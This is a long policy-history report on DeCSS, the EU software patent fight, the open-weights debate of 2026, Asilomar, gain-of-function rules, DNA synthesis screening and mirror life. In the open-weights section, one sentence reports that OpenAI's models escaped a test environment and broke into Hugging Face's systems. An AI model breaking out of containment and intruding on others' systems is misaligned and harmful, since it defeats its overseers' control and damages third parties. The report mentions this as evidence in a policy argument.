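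The ban soon affected them. DVD films were encrypted with a system called CSS, and only licensed players had the keys. In October 1999 Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, posted DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption. He said it was a step towards a DVD player for Linux, which had no licensed one. Eight film studios sued several people who had put DeCSS online, and the hacking magazine *2600* fought the case with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

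The judge ruled for the studios in August 2000. He banned the magazine from posting the program and from knowingly linking to sites that did. He was not persuaded by the Linux argument, partly because DeCSS ran on Windows. A federal appeals court upheld the ruling in November 2001. It accepted the developers' argument that computer code can be speech, but it compared DeCSS to a skeleton key and held that Congress could regulate what the program did, which was to unlock films.

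Programmers protested by publishing DeCSS in forms that were harder to call a tool. They printed it on T-shirts, and Seth Schoen turned the method into a poem of 456 haiku. In July 2001 the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer who had come to Las Vegas to speak about the weak protection on Adobe's electronic books. After protests, Adobe withdrew its support for the prosecution within a week, and the government later dropped the charges against him. *Code is Speech* (Coleman, 2009) gives the two arrests and the haiku a prominent place in its account of how developers became political.

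The protests may have saved Sklyarov, but they did not change the Act. Opponents have since had to ask the Librarian of Congress for exemptions, which expire every three years unless renewed. The studios won the formal decision but got much less than they wanted, because DeCSS and its successors stayed easy to find and Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen twice in 2003.

### The European software patent directive

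Copyright protects the text of a program, so a programmer can write a different one that does the same job, but a patent can cover the method itself. Programmers can infringe a patent they have never heard of. Large companies can afford to search for patents and trade licences with each other, but volunteers who give their work away have neither the money for licences nor patents to trade.

The European Patent Convention of 1973 excludes computer programs "as such" from patents. The European Patent Office, which applies the convention, had interpreted this exclusion narrowly and granted thousands of patents on inventions that used software, but national courts did not always agree with it. In February 2002 the European Commission proposed a directive, a law that member states must put into their own legislation, to make the rules uniform. Under the proposal, software would be patentable if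 it made a "technical contribution", a condition that critics thought almost any software could meet.

The Foundation for a Free Information Infrastructure (FFII), which programmers founded in Munich in 1999, led the campaign against the EU's proposed software patent directive. FFII members read patents the European Patent Office had already granted and labelled a picture of an ordinary online shop with about 20 of them, which officials could look up, to show that features such as the shopping basket could infringe. Supporters collected several hundred thousand signatures, marched in Brussels and shut their websites in protest. Small software firms joined in, and Red Hat, MySQL and the German internet company 1&1 paid for part of the campaign in its later stages.

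In September 2003 the European Parliament passed the directive by 361 votes to 157, but with amendments that reversed much of its effect. Under the amendments, data processing would not have counted as a field of technology, nobody could have patented a program on its own, and using a patented method to make two systems work together would not have been infringement. During the debate Frits Bolkestein, the commissioner responsible, warned members that governments could instead renegotiate the patent convention without the Parliament.

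The Council, where the member states' governments vote, agreed in May 2004 on a text that removed most of these amendments. Poland then delayed its formal adoption, and in February 2005 the Parliament asked the Commission to start again with a new proposal. The Commission refused, and the Council adopted its text in March. To change it, the Parliament now needed votes from a majority of all its members, not just of those present.

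On 6 July 2005 the European Parliament rejected the software patent directive by 648 votes to 14, with 18 abstentions. *Patenting software in EU remains divisive* (Oskar L., 2005), a reposted news report, called a rejection at this stage unprecedented. The Commission stood by its earlier promise not to make another proposal, according to eWeek's *EU Rejects Controversial Software Patents Proposal* (2005).

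### Who won the vote

FFII's *European Parliament says No to software patents* (2005) presented the rejection of the bill as the logical answer to the Commission's refusal to start again. But 648 members voted to reject it, far more than the campaign had ever had on its side. The European Parliament's official record, *Patent law* (2005), notes that Michel Rocard, the former French prime minister who handled the bill, described the chamber as evenly split. All the political groups chose rejection because each feared that the other side might win the vote on amendments.

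Bodoni reported in *EU software patent law ambitions finally over* that the directive's final text had few backers in either lobby and that both were satisfied with its rejection. This suggests a rival account, that the large firms killed the directive to avoid an amended one, which is partly right. EICTA, the trade body that represented Microsoft and Nokia, was displeased, according to Information Age's *EU rejects software patents* (2005). Yet its head, Mark MacGann, also called the rejection wise because it had spared industry a law that might have narrowed patents. Both reactions make sense if the firms had wanted the Council's text but accepted having no directive.

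| Possible outcome | Large firms' preference | Campaigners' preference |
|---|---|---|
| The Council's text | First | Last |
| No directive | Second | Second |
| A text with Parliament's limits on patents | Last | First |

Rejection was both sides' second choice. The vote was so lopsided because the firms retreated, fearing amendments that the campaigners had helped put into Parliament's 2003 text. The firms had supported the directive for three years and had the Commission and most governments on their side, so without the campaign a version close to the Commission's would probably have passed that year. The campaigners therefore deserve most of the credit for stopping the directive, but little for the size of the majority.

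Parliament's anger at the Council and Commission also helped the campaigners. *The European software patent vote*, published on LWN, a news site that Linux developers read, attributed the vote to the text's unpopularity with everyone and to members' resentment of how the other two institutions had treated them. It did not think Parliament had suddenly understood that software patents were a bad idea. If the Commission had agreed to start again, the campaigners would have had to win the same argument a second time.

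The European campaign differed from the fight over the American copyright act mostly in timing and allies. European developers organised before the law passed, when the legislature could still reject it in a single vote, and part of the software industry supported them. American developers were asking courts to overturn a law already in force, and no large industry needed DeCSS.

### What the vote left unchanged

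The European Patent Office is not part of the EU, and rejecting the directive did not change its practice. FFII acknowledged on the day of the vote that the problems the office had created "remain unsolved" (statement reposted in Herko, 2005, *European Parliament Says No to Software Patents*). The Free Software Foundation Europe, which had also wanted rejection, proposed a new body to supervise the office (Pinsent Masons, *Patents directive killed by European Parliament*), but governments did not create one.

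The European Patent Office still asks whether a program solves a technical problem. It can grant a patent on software that makes a car's brakes work better, but it refused one on a system for calculating pension benefits because the improvement was to business administration. In 2008 the office's president asked its highest board to clarify the rules for programs. The board declined in 2010 because it found no real conflict between earlier decisions.

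Some of what the directive would have done came about through the Unified Patent Court, which opened in June 2023. Its founding treaty did not change the exclusion of programs "as such", but owners of software patents granted by the European Patent Office can now enforce them across most EU countries with one judgment. Although the campaigners had blocked the directive, the office could still decide what counts as a program "as such".

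### From source code to model weights

The argument for open code has since moved to AI. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it responds. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The analogy with source code is imperfect, because nobody can read billions of numbers and see what they do, as a programmer can with code. Developers of open-weight models also rarely publish their training data. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, published a definition for AI. Most open-weight models don't meet it, because it requires the training code and detailed information about the data as well as the weights.

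The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* points out that community review generally makes open software more secure, but users can easily remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and no one can recall the weights once they are released.

US officials first examined the question in detail in 2024. That July, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. NTIA asked about "marginal risk", meaning how much danger open weights add beyond that of closed models and other tools. For example, if a model explains how to make a poison already described in library books, releasing it adds little risk. NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. California's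 legislature was then considering SB 1047, which CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* listed as a proposal to limit open models.

The method puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. That is reasonable while models are weak, because early limits would stop research and competition to prevent harms that may never occur. It is riskier when models improve quickly, because proof of harm may come only after the weights are public. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) reported that NTIA admitted it offered "relatively little insight" into future models.

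In Europe, open-source groups helped shape the law. In July 2023 GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and others published joint proposals for the EU's AI Act, and the final text of 2024 contains exemptions for open-source developers. Those who release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its weights and architecture, need not write the technical documentation that other developers owe to regulators and customers. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also exclude licences that forbid commercial use or require the largest companies to ask for permission. The exemption therefore benefits small developers most.

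The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, also published in July 2025, encouraged developers to release open models but did not require it. Officials argued that open American models could become global standards and so extend American influence. The Chinese company DeepSeek had startled officials in Washington in January 2025 with a strong open-weight model. Openness now had a powerful official justification, but it was based on competition with China and had little to do with the freedom to study and share code.

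### The 2026 letter

That justification came under strain in July 2026, when the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best American models and Washington discussed banning or limiting Chinese ones. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published a letter opposing restrictions on open weights. The letter, reproduced in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), opens with the open-source pioneers of the 1980s. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, drew the same parallel, according to Fortune (2026).

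The signatories conceded that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models can also fail or leak. A recent incident supported the second point. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment that month and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. The incident also supports the other side, since anyone could misuse a model with the same abilities if its weights were public.

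Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, opposed a ban but did not share the signatories' confidence. He wrote in Anthropic's position statement that biology may favour attackers, because a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly while a defence takes years to deliver. He wanted safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, tighter control of chips, and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Masnick (2026), a critic at the website Techdirt, replied that Anthropic wanted to ban everything that makes open models good. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would gain from limits on open ones. Its opponents had interests too. James (2026) observed in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that none of the original 25 sold access to a closed frontier model.

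*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle course, in which developers would decide how openly to release a model based on a rigorous assessment of its risks. American rules of this kind would not reach most of the strongest open models, which are Chinese. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills. Tests on American open models might therefore give defenders only a few months, though that could be enough to repair many flaws.

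On 4 August the White House told AI companies how it would test new models before release. The scheme is voluntary and exempts American open-weight models, though Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that these might face review later if their abilities advanced sharply. The exemption came 11 days after the letter, but President Trump had ordered the testing in June, and David Sacks, a White House adviser, already publicly championed open weights. The letter probably strengthened a position that part of the administration already held. It did less for the signatories' request for public investment. Two weeks later, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) described a list of 15 critical technologies that omitted open-weight AI.

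Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether model weights are speech, and argues that any licensing scheme should include free-speech protections either way. The DeCSS ruling suggests that developers might not gain much even if weights are speech, since a court could again let the government regulate what the weights do.

Beijing may also restrict foreign access to Chinese models, and American campaigners have no say in that decision. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, and Beijing later published draft export controls.

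### Volunteers and companies

By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed the letter. Google and OpenAI joined within days, but Anthropic did not sign. Microsoft, Nokia, Siemens and SAP signed the letter, which paid tribute to the open-source movement, although all four had backed the software patent directive. The Linux Foundation, Mozilla and EleutherAI, a research group that began with volunteers, also signed, but Debian and the Free Software Foundation did not.

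Individuals have also campaigned for open models. The ATOM Project, a petition for more American open models, lists people instead of companies, though its prominent signatories include the head of Hugging Face and a research director at Nvidia. Volunteers improve and test open models, but training a leading one costs far more than they can raise, so they rely on companies to release the weights. Companies release them while it suits their business, and a company that takes the lead may prefer to keep its next model closed.

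Open-source developers once had leverage because others depended on them, but now they partly depend on companies such as Hugging Face. In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, which more than 18 million people use, for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026), then Nvidia's CEO, promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's chips. He resigned ten weeks later, according to PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026), so his successors will decide whether to keep that promise.

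## Self-regulation: biologists and dangerous research

Cryptographers and open-source developers mostly wanted governments to leave their work alone. Molecular biologists wanted that too, but in the 1970s they offered to hold back their most dangerous experiments if scientists could write the rules and Congress stayed out. Officials got restraint they did not know how to design, and scientists got rules they could loosen as they learned more. This fits Gieryn's account of boundary work that protects a profession's autonomy. AI companies have since offered governments a similar exchange through voluntary commitments.

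In the United States the arrangement lasted for half a century. It came under strain when biologists disagreed in public about the risks of their work, and in July 2026 the government banned federal funding for a class of experiments.

### The meeting at Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy this recombinant DNA in bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned an experiment of this kind using DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He postponed it after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria infected people.

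In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards. One would have given bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other would have used DNA from animal viruses. The 11 signatories also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting. They had no authority over anyone else's laboratory, but as far as historians can tell, the moratorium held.

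The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) counts some 150 people there, mostly American scientists, along with representatives of companies and government agencies and 16 journalists. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) describes the meeting's task as reviewing the science and discussing how to deal with the hazards. The participants replaced the moratorium with a sliding scale, on which riskier experiments required stricter containment, and agreed to keep postponing the most dangerous ones. On the last evening, lawyers had warned them that they might be liable if a laboratory worker fell ill. The organisers wrote the statement overnight, and most participants approved it the next morning.

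NIH's new advisory committee first met the day after the conference ended. In June 1976, NIH issued guidelines that turned the sliding scale into conditions for its grants. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia fairly credits the conference with these guidelines, but the 1974 letter's request for a committee also mattered, because it meant a body was ready to receive what the scientists had agreed.

### The questions left off the agenda

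The organisers excluded biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes from the meeting's agenda. GMWatch (2025), which campaigns against genetically modified crops, quotes the historian Charles Weiner as writing that Asilomar concentrated "on the means, not the ends". The participants also said little about ownership, although Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic method three months earlier. The method's inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had both signed the 1974 letter.

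This narrow agenda probably made agreement possible, since 150 people could settle levels of containment in four days but not the ethics of changing human heredity. It also determined who counted as an expert, because microbiologists know how to keep bacteria inside a laboratory but have no special knowledge of whether society should want the research.

Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, objected to self-regulation in Ausubel, Beckwith and colleagues' *Open Letter to the Asilomar Conference on Hazards of Recombinant DNA*. Several signatories were molecular biologists. They compared letting molecular biologists regulate themselves to letting the tobacco industry limit cigarettes. They wanted the moratorium to continue, and they wanted technicians, cleaners and the public to have a say because those people would bear the risk. The meeting kept to the organisers' agenda.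 Science for the People's later article *Dealing With Experts* argued that visible disagreement among experts had made the public more sceptical and had opened the question of who should control science.

The critics did better in local politics. In 1976 Harvard planned a new laboratory for recombinant DNA, and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held public hearings and asked for a pause. It appointed a board of residents, none of them molecular biologists, who spent months questioning scientists on both sides. The board recommended letting the research go ahead with somewhat stricter precautions than NIH required, and the city adopted its recommendations as law in February 1977. The board's decision weakens the claim that only specialists could handle the subject.

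Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research in 1977. Scientists lobbied hard against them and none passed, so the national rules remained conditions on grants that did not bind private companies. NIH relaxed its guidelines repeatedly from 1978 onwards, as experience accumulated and no one fell ill from a recombinant organism. Supporters of Asilomar see this as proof that flexible rules work. The good record may equally be due to a small hazard, in which case we can learn little from Asilomar about how scientists would manage a large one.

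The guidelines are now close to being replaced. NIH's draft policy, *Request for Comment* (August 2026), would extend them to all biological hazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk work.

### The ferret experiments

The H5N1 strain of bird flu seldom infects people, but it has killed about half of those with confirmed infections. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams, Ron Fouchier's in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reported making versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The experiments showed that H5N1 could become contagious among mammals, which some virologists had doubted. They did not show that the altered viruses would spread among people, and the ferrets that caught them through the air did not die.

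Scientists call such work gain-of-function research because it gives an organism a new ability. Fouchier and Kawaoka argued that health officials could watch for the same changes in wild viruses. Critics replied that the teams had created the danger they wanted to prevent.

The US government referred the two papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts. In December 2011 the board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Its advice was not binding. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced a voluntary 60-day pause on this kind of experiment. The pause lasted a year. In February a World Health Organization meeting made up largely of flu specialists favoured full publication.

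The board met again in late March 2012 to consider revised papers. Its members voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. They explained that the new versions made the risks clearer, and that officials had found no practical way to share the withheld details only with people who needed them. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained that NIH had arranged the meeting to produce this result.

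While the board was meeting, the government issued a policy on "dual use research of concern", meaning research that others could misuse to cause harm. Federal agencies would review projects that involved any of 15 dangerous agents and might have one of seven effects, such as making the agent spread more easily. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* describes two more documents from February 2013, a month after the flu researchers ended their pause. Like the 1976 guidelines, these rules worked through research funding and left much of the checking to universities.

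### Two estimates of the same risk

In the summer of 2014, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and it admitted that it had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers on the National Institutes of Health campus found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. In July the Cambridge Working Group, a group of scientists who had met at Harvard, called for a halt to experiments that might create a pandemic virus until there was a credible assessment of the risks and benefits. A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that researchers could do the work safely under existing rules and that stopping it would leave the world less prepared.

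Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist and a founder of the Cambridge Working Group, published an estimate with Thomas Inglesby in December 2014. They started from safety records of high-containment American laboratories, which suggested about two accidental infections for every 1,000 laboratory-years. They took the chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic as between 5 and 60 per cent:

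0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or one pandemic per 10,000 laboratory-years

0.002 × 0.6 ≈ 0.001, or one pandemic per 1,000 laboratory-years

Multiplying the estimated yearly risk of a flu pandemic by its possible death toll, from about 20 million to 1.4 billion, gave an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory did this work.

Fouchier replied in 2015 with an estimate for his own laboratory. He multiplied together the chances that each safeguard would fail, including the sealed equipment, staff vaccinations and the plan to isolate anyone exposed. He concluded that a pandemic would happen far less often than once in 33 billion years.

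Lipsitch and Inglesby used records from laboratories that worked with other organisms. Many of these laboratories took fewer precautions than Fouchier's in Rotterdam, so the pair's estimate of the risk may be too high for his. Fouchier's method has a worse flaw, because multiplying small probabilities gives the right answer only if the safeguards fail independently, and one mistake can defeat several of them. For example, a worker who does not notice an exposure will not report it, and so will not be isolated. The CDC's accidents happened in laboratories that also had several layers of protection. Neither side could quantify the benefits, so agreeing on the risk would not have settled the argument.

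In October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers with existing grants to pause voluntarily. The advisory board studied the issue for 18 months and concluded in 2016 that only a small share of gain-of-function research needed extra review. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework consistent with that conclusion and lifted the pause. Under the framework, a panel of federal officials would privately review the projects that funding agencies chose to send it.

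The Cambridge Working Group had won a pause and a review. But the agencies that funded the research still decided what the review panel saw, and the panel considered only a handful of projects in its first few years.

### From the pandemic to a ban

After COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, the public learned that NIH had helped pay for experiments on bat coronaviruses at a laboratory there. NIH staff had decided that the work fell outside the 2017 framework, so the panel never examined it. The viruses in those experiments were only distant relatives of the one that causes COVID-19, and nobody has established how the pandemic began. But the episode gave critics in Congress an example of an agency judging the risks of its own grants.

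The Biden administration published stricter rules in May 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributed them to the pandemic and concerns about Wuhan, and noted they were narrower than a 2023 proposal. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) found both camps fairly content. Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus, though he criticised its secrecy. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who had warned against impeding useful research, said the policy's success would depend on how officials interpreted it.

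The rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to replace the rules. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, while other experts thought it was so vague that it could stop useful studies. The deadline passed without a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers University geneticist and critic of the research, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay. He had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor until the agency let him go that August.

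The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), bans federal funding for research that is likely to have any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a biological agent spread more easily, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. Projects that only might have such an outcome go to a single review board that is outside the funding agencies and whose members must have no conflicts of interest. Researchers must certify in writing whether their work is covered, and those who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

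Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a country or institution on a government list of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the White House will convene a group to monitor the use of AI in biology instead of refusing to fund it.

NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) presented the policy as the first explicit prohibition of its kind. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objected that the banned categories were too broad and would hamper the response to future outbreaks. The society's strategy chief said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead. Lipsitch, now at Stanford, said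 agencies could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

The projects already suspended give his worry some support. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), 40 projects that agencies paused in 2025 were still on hold in September 2026. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The suspension continues until agencies have issued guidance and set up the review system, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to create their own review committees. The ban does not cover private research without federal money, and according to the policy, only a new law could cover all of it.

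### Who caused the changes and who wrote the text

| Change in US rules | What had just happened | What specialists had contributed |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 oversight policy | The ferret experiments | A list of seven worrying effects |
| 2014 funding pause | Accidents at government laboratories | The Cambridge Working Group's call for a halt |
| 2017 framework | Three years of paused funding | The advisory board's 2016 recommendations |
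| 2024 policy | COVID-19 and the dispute over Wuhan | The advisory board's 2023 recommendations |
| 2025 order and 2026 ban | A change of government | The same seven effects, and the case for an independent board |

The timing suggests that events and elections influenced officials more than the specialists' arguments did. Lipsitch and others had argued their case for some time before the 2014 accidents, and the strongest measure came from a new president whose supporters widely blamed a laboratory for the pandemic.

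Specialists supplied the list of outcomes in the 2026 ban, but politicians decided how to use it. The ban's seven outcomes match, almost word for word, the seven effects in the 2012 policy, which came out of earlier work by the advisory board and by a National Academies committee that reported in 2004. Those experts had wanted to identify research that needed a closer look. The Trump administration used their list to identify research that could not get federal money, and applied it to every biological agent instead of 15.

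The independent board can be traced more directly to particular people. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers and an early member of the Cambridge Working Group, had argued for years that agencies should not judge the projects they fund, including to a Senate subcommittee in 2022. He probably could not have got the board without the pandemic. But a government that only wanted to punish virologists could have stopped at a ban, so he and his allies may well be the reason the policy also moved review out of the funding agencies.

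Defenders of the research fared worst. In 2017 they kept a system in which funders decided what reviewers saw. The Wuhan grant later made that system hard to justify, and the defenders had little influence over its replacement. The 2024 rules, which both camps could accept, might have lasted if they had come before the pandemic.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists can order custom DNA from companies that manufacture it. Someone could use this service to obtain a dangerous virus without access to a sample. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* had a small, harmless fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. To screen an order, a company checks what it contains and who the customer is before sending anything.

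*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how manufacturers began screening on their own initiative. Seven firms formed a consortium in 2006, partly to prevent misuse and partly to lobby for sensible rules before Congress wrote bad ones. A 2004 law against making smallpox had alarmed them because its wording arguably covered the harmless virus in the vaccine. They offered the government much the same exchange as the biologists at Asilomar had.

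Competition made it hard for the firms to do what they had agreed to do, because having human experts check orders was expensive and the price of DNA was falling. In 2009 two large manufacturers proposed a faster, fully automatic check that critics considered weaker, but withdrew it within months. That November five firms founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members screen orders to a common standard.

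The advisory board recommended in December 2006 that federal funding depend on buying from firms that screen orders. The government issued only voluntary guidance in 2010 and did not adopt the board's idea until OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). The 2025 executive order called for revising or replacing that framework within 90 days. EBRC (2025), a consortium of engineering biologists, sent the White House its suggestions. The new policy appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

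Under the new policy, scientists with federal life-science grants may buy DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check every order above a minimum length with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified, and must report suspicious orders. The policy also covers machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes* lists compliance dates of 13 July 2027 for DNA and 11 October 2027 for the machines. The policy's main gap is that private laboratories without federal grants can still buy from anyone. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two staff members of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, raises this problem. A later president can also rewrite the policy.

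Closing that gap would take an act of Congress. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in January 2026 to cover the private market, and a House bill followed on 31 August. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists the House bill as still in committee. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a letter supporting mandatory screening, along with Nobel laureates and DNA manufacturers, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from FAI, whose staff helped organise the letter. Manufacturers that already screen would gain from a law that put the same cost on their rivals. AI companies have a reason to prefer screening by DNA suppliers to tighter limits on their own models.

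*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) explains this progress with Kingdon's three streams. It counts 3 federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018 and 18 since 2022, and treats the increase as evidence of an open policy window, which is partly circular. Its account of the causes is stronger, since the pandemic and fear of AI-assisted weapons both arose outside the screening campaign. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* also linked the administration's renewed interest in biosecurity to fear of AI. This campaign got further than many others because the specialists had a tested proposal ready when officials became afraid.

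Screening is much less common worldwide. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Britain has voluntary guidance, and the European Commission proposed a binding law in December 2025, with fines of up to 5 per cent of global revenue. The funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad and colleagues, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). A customer refused by one company can try another, so the remaining suppliers would still matter a great deal.

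### The warning about mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against it. The microbes and viruses that normally keep bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it.

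In December 2024, 38 scientists described this danger in *Science*, alongside a technical report of about 300 pages, and recommended that nobody create such an organism. They thought one was at least a decade away. Some of them had hoped to build one, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up her project. Nobody can test the warning safely, so its credibility rests largely on the range of specialists who signed it and on some of them having given up plans to build the organism.

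Two months later the subject came up at a meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar. Connecticut Public (2025) reported that about 300 people took part, many of them born after 1975, and described an effort to invite younger people from around the world. Conferences on mirror life followed in Paris and Manchester that year.

The warning had reached American policy by July 2026, when the new rules on dangerous research listed the creation of mirror organisms among the work that federal agencies may not fund. Mirror organisms appear only in two footnotes, but their inclusion is better evidence of specialists' influence than most of the policy. No accident or election had made mirror life a public issue, and officials would hardly have thought of it without the scientists' report. But they were already writing a ban on dangerous biology, so adding another item was easy.

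It also required biologists to give up little, because no laboratory was close to making a mirror cell and no industry depended on one, whereas virologists in the gain-of-function dispute were defending grants and careers. But Huxiu reported that scientists disagree about whether to ban the research now, and that no government has passed a law against it. Nonliving mirror-image molecules may make useful drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly. Researchers who want those drugs need some of the same techniques needed to build a mirror cell, and they have not agreed at which step the work should stop.

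## Which factors decided the past cases

Biologists obtained rules for recombinant DNA that lasted half a century, although nobody had shown that the research was dangerous. Cryptographers publicly broke a government chip, but they owed much of their success to software companies. These cases suggest different lessons about what makes outsiders influential. Comparing eleven outcomes on the same factors gives a rough idea of which lessons hold more widely.

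### Eleven outcomes compared

In the table, a question mark means that a reasonable person could choose a different answer.

| Outcome | Demand | Checkable demonstration | Cohesion | Powerful economic ally | Security agencies opposed | Venue had to answer | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS trials | Building | Partly | Yes? | No | No | No | Implementation |
| Drexler's study | Building | No | No? | No | No | No | Attention |
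| ABM Treaty | Building | Partly | Partly | No | Partly? | No | Durability? |
| CFCs | Building | Yes? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes? | Durability |
| Clipper | Blocking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Durability? |
| Encryption exports | Blocking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Durability |
| CALEA | Blocking | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Formal decision (concessions only) |
| Software patents | Blocking | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Formal decision |
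| Copyright act | Blocking | No? | Yes? | No | No | Yes | Framing |
| Asilomar | Building? | No | Yes? | No | No | No | Durability |
| Gain-of-function limits | Building? | No | No? | No | No | No | Formal decision |

The type of demand is unclear in the two biology cases. The scientists at Asilomar wanted new rules but also wanted to keep Congress from legislating, and critics of gain-of-function research wanted both to stop some funding and to create an independent reviewer.

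Blaze's attack on Clipper and the DES machine are the clearest demonstrations that others could check. Chemists could repeat the laboratory work on CFCs, but in 1987 nobody had yet established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. "Partly" covers claims that opponents could test only in part. Researchers could run a trial with looser entry rules, engineers could test interceptors but not Soviet reactions, and officials could look up the patents on an online shop but could not check what harm those patents would do. DeCSS worked, but it proved only that the locks on films were weak, which was a reason the studios wanted legal protection.

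The cohesion column covers everyone who had technical knowledge but no formal power over the decision, whichever side they took. Drexler and the critics of gain-of-function research get a "no" because other scientists publicly opposed them, even though each camp was united. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and other privacy groups disagreed over CALEA. AIDS activists split only after their main successes. Science for the People opposed the organisers of Asilomar. American programmers agreed about DeCSS but had barely organised when Congress passed the copyright act.

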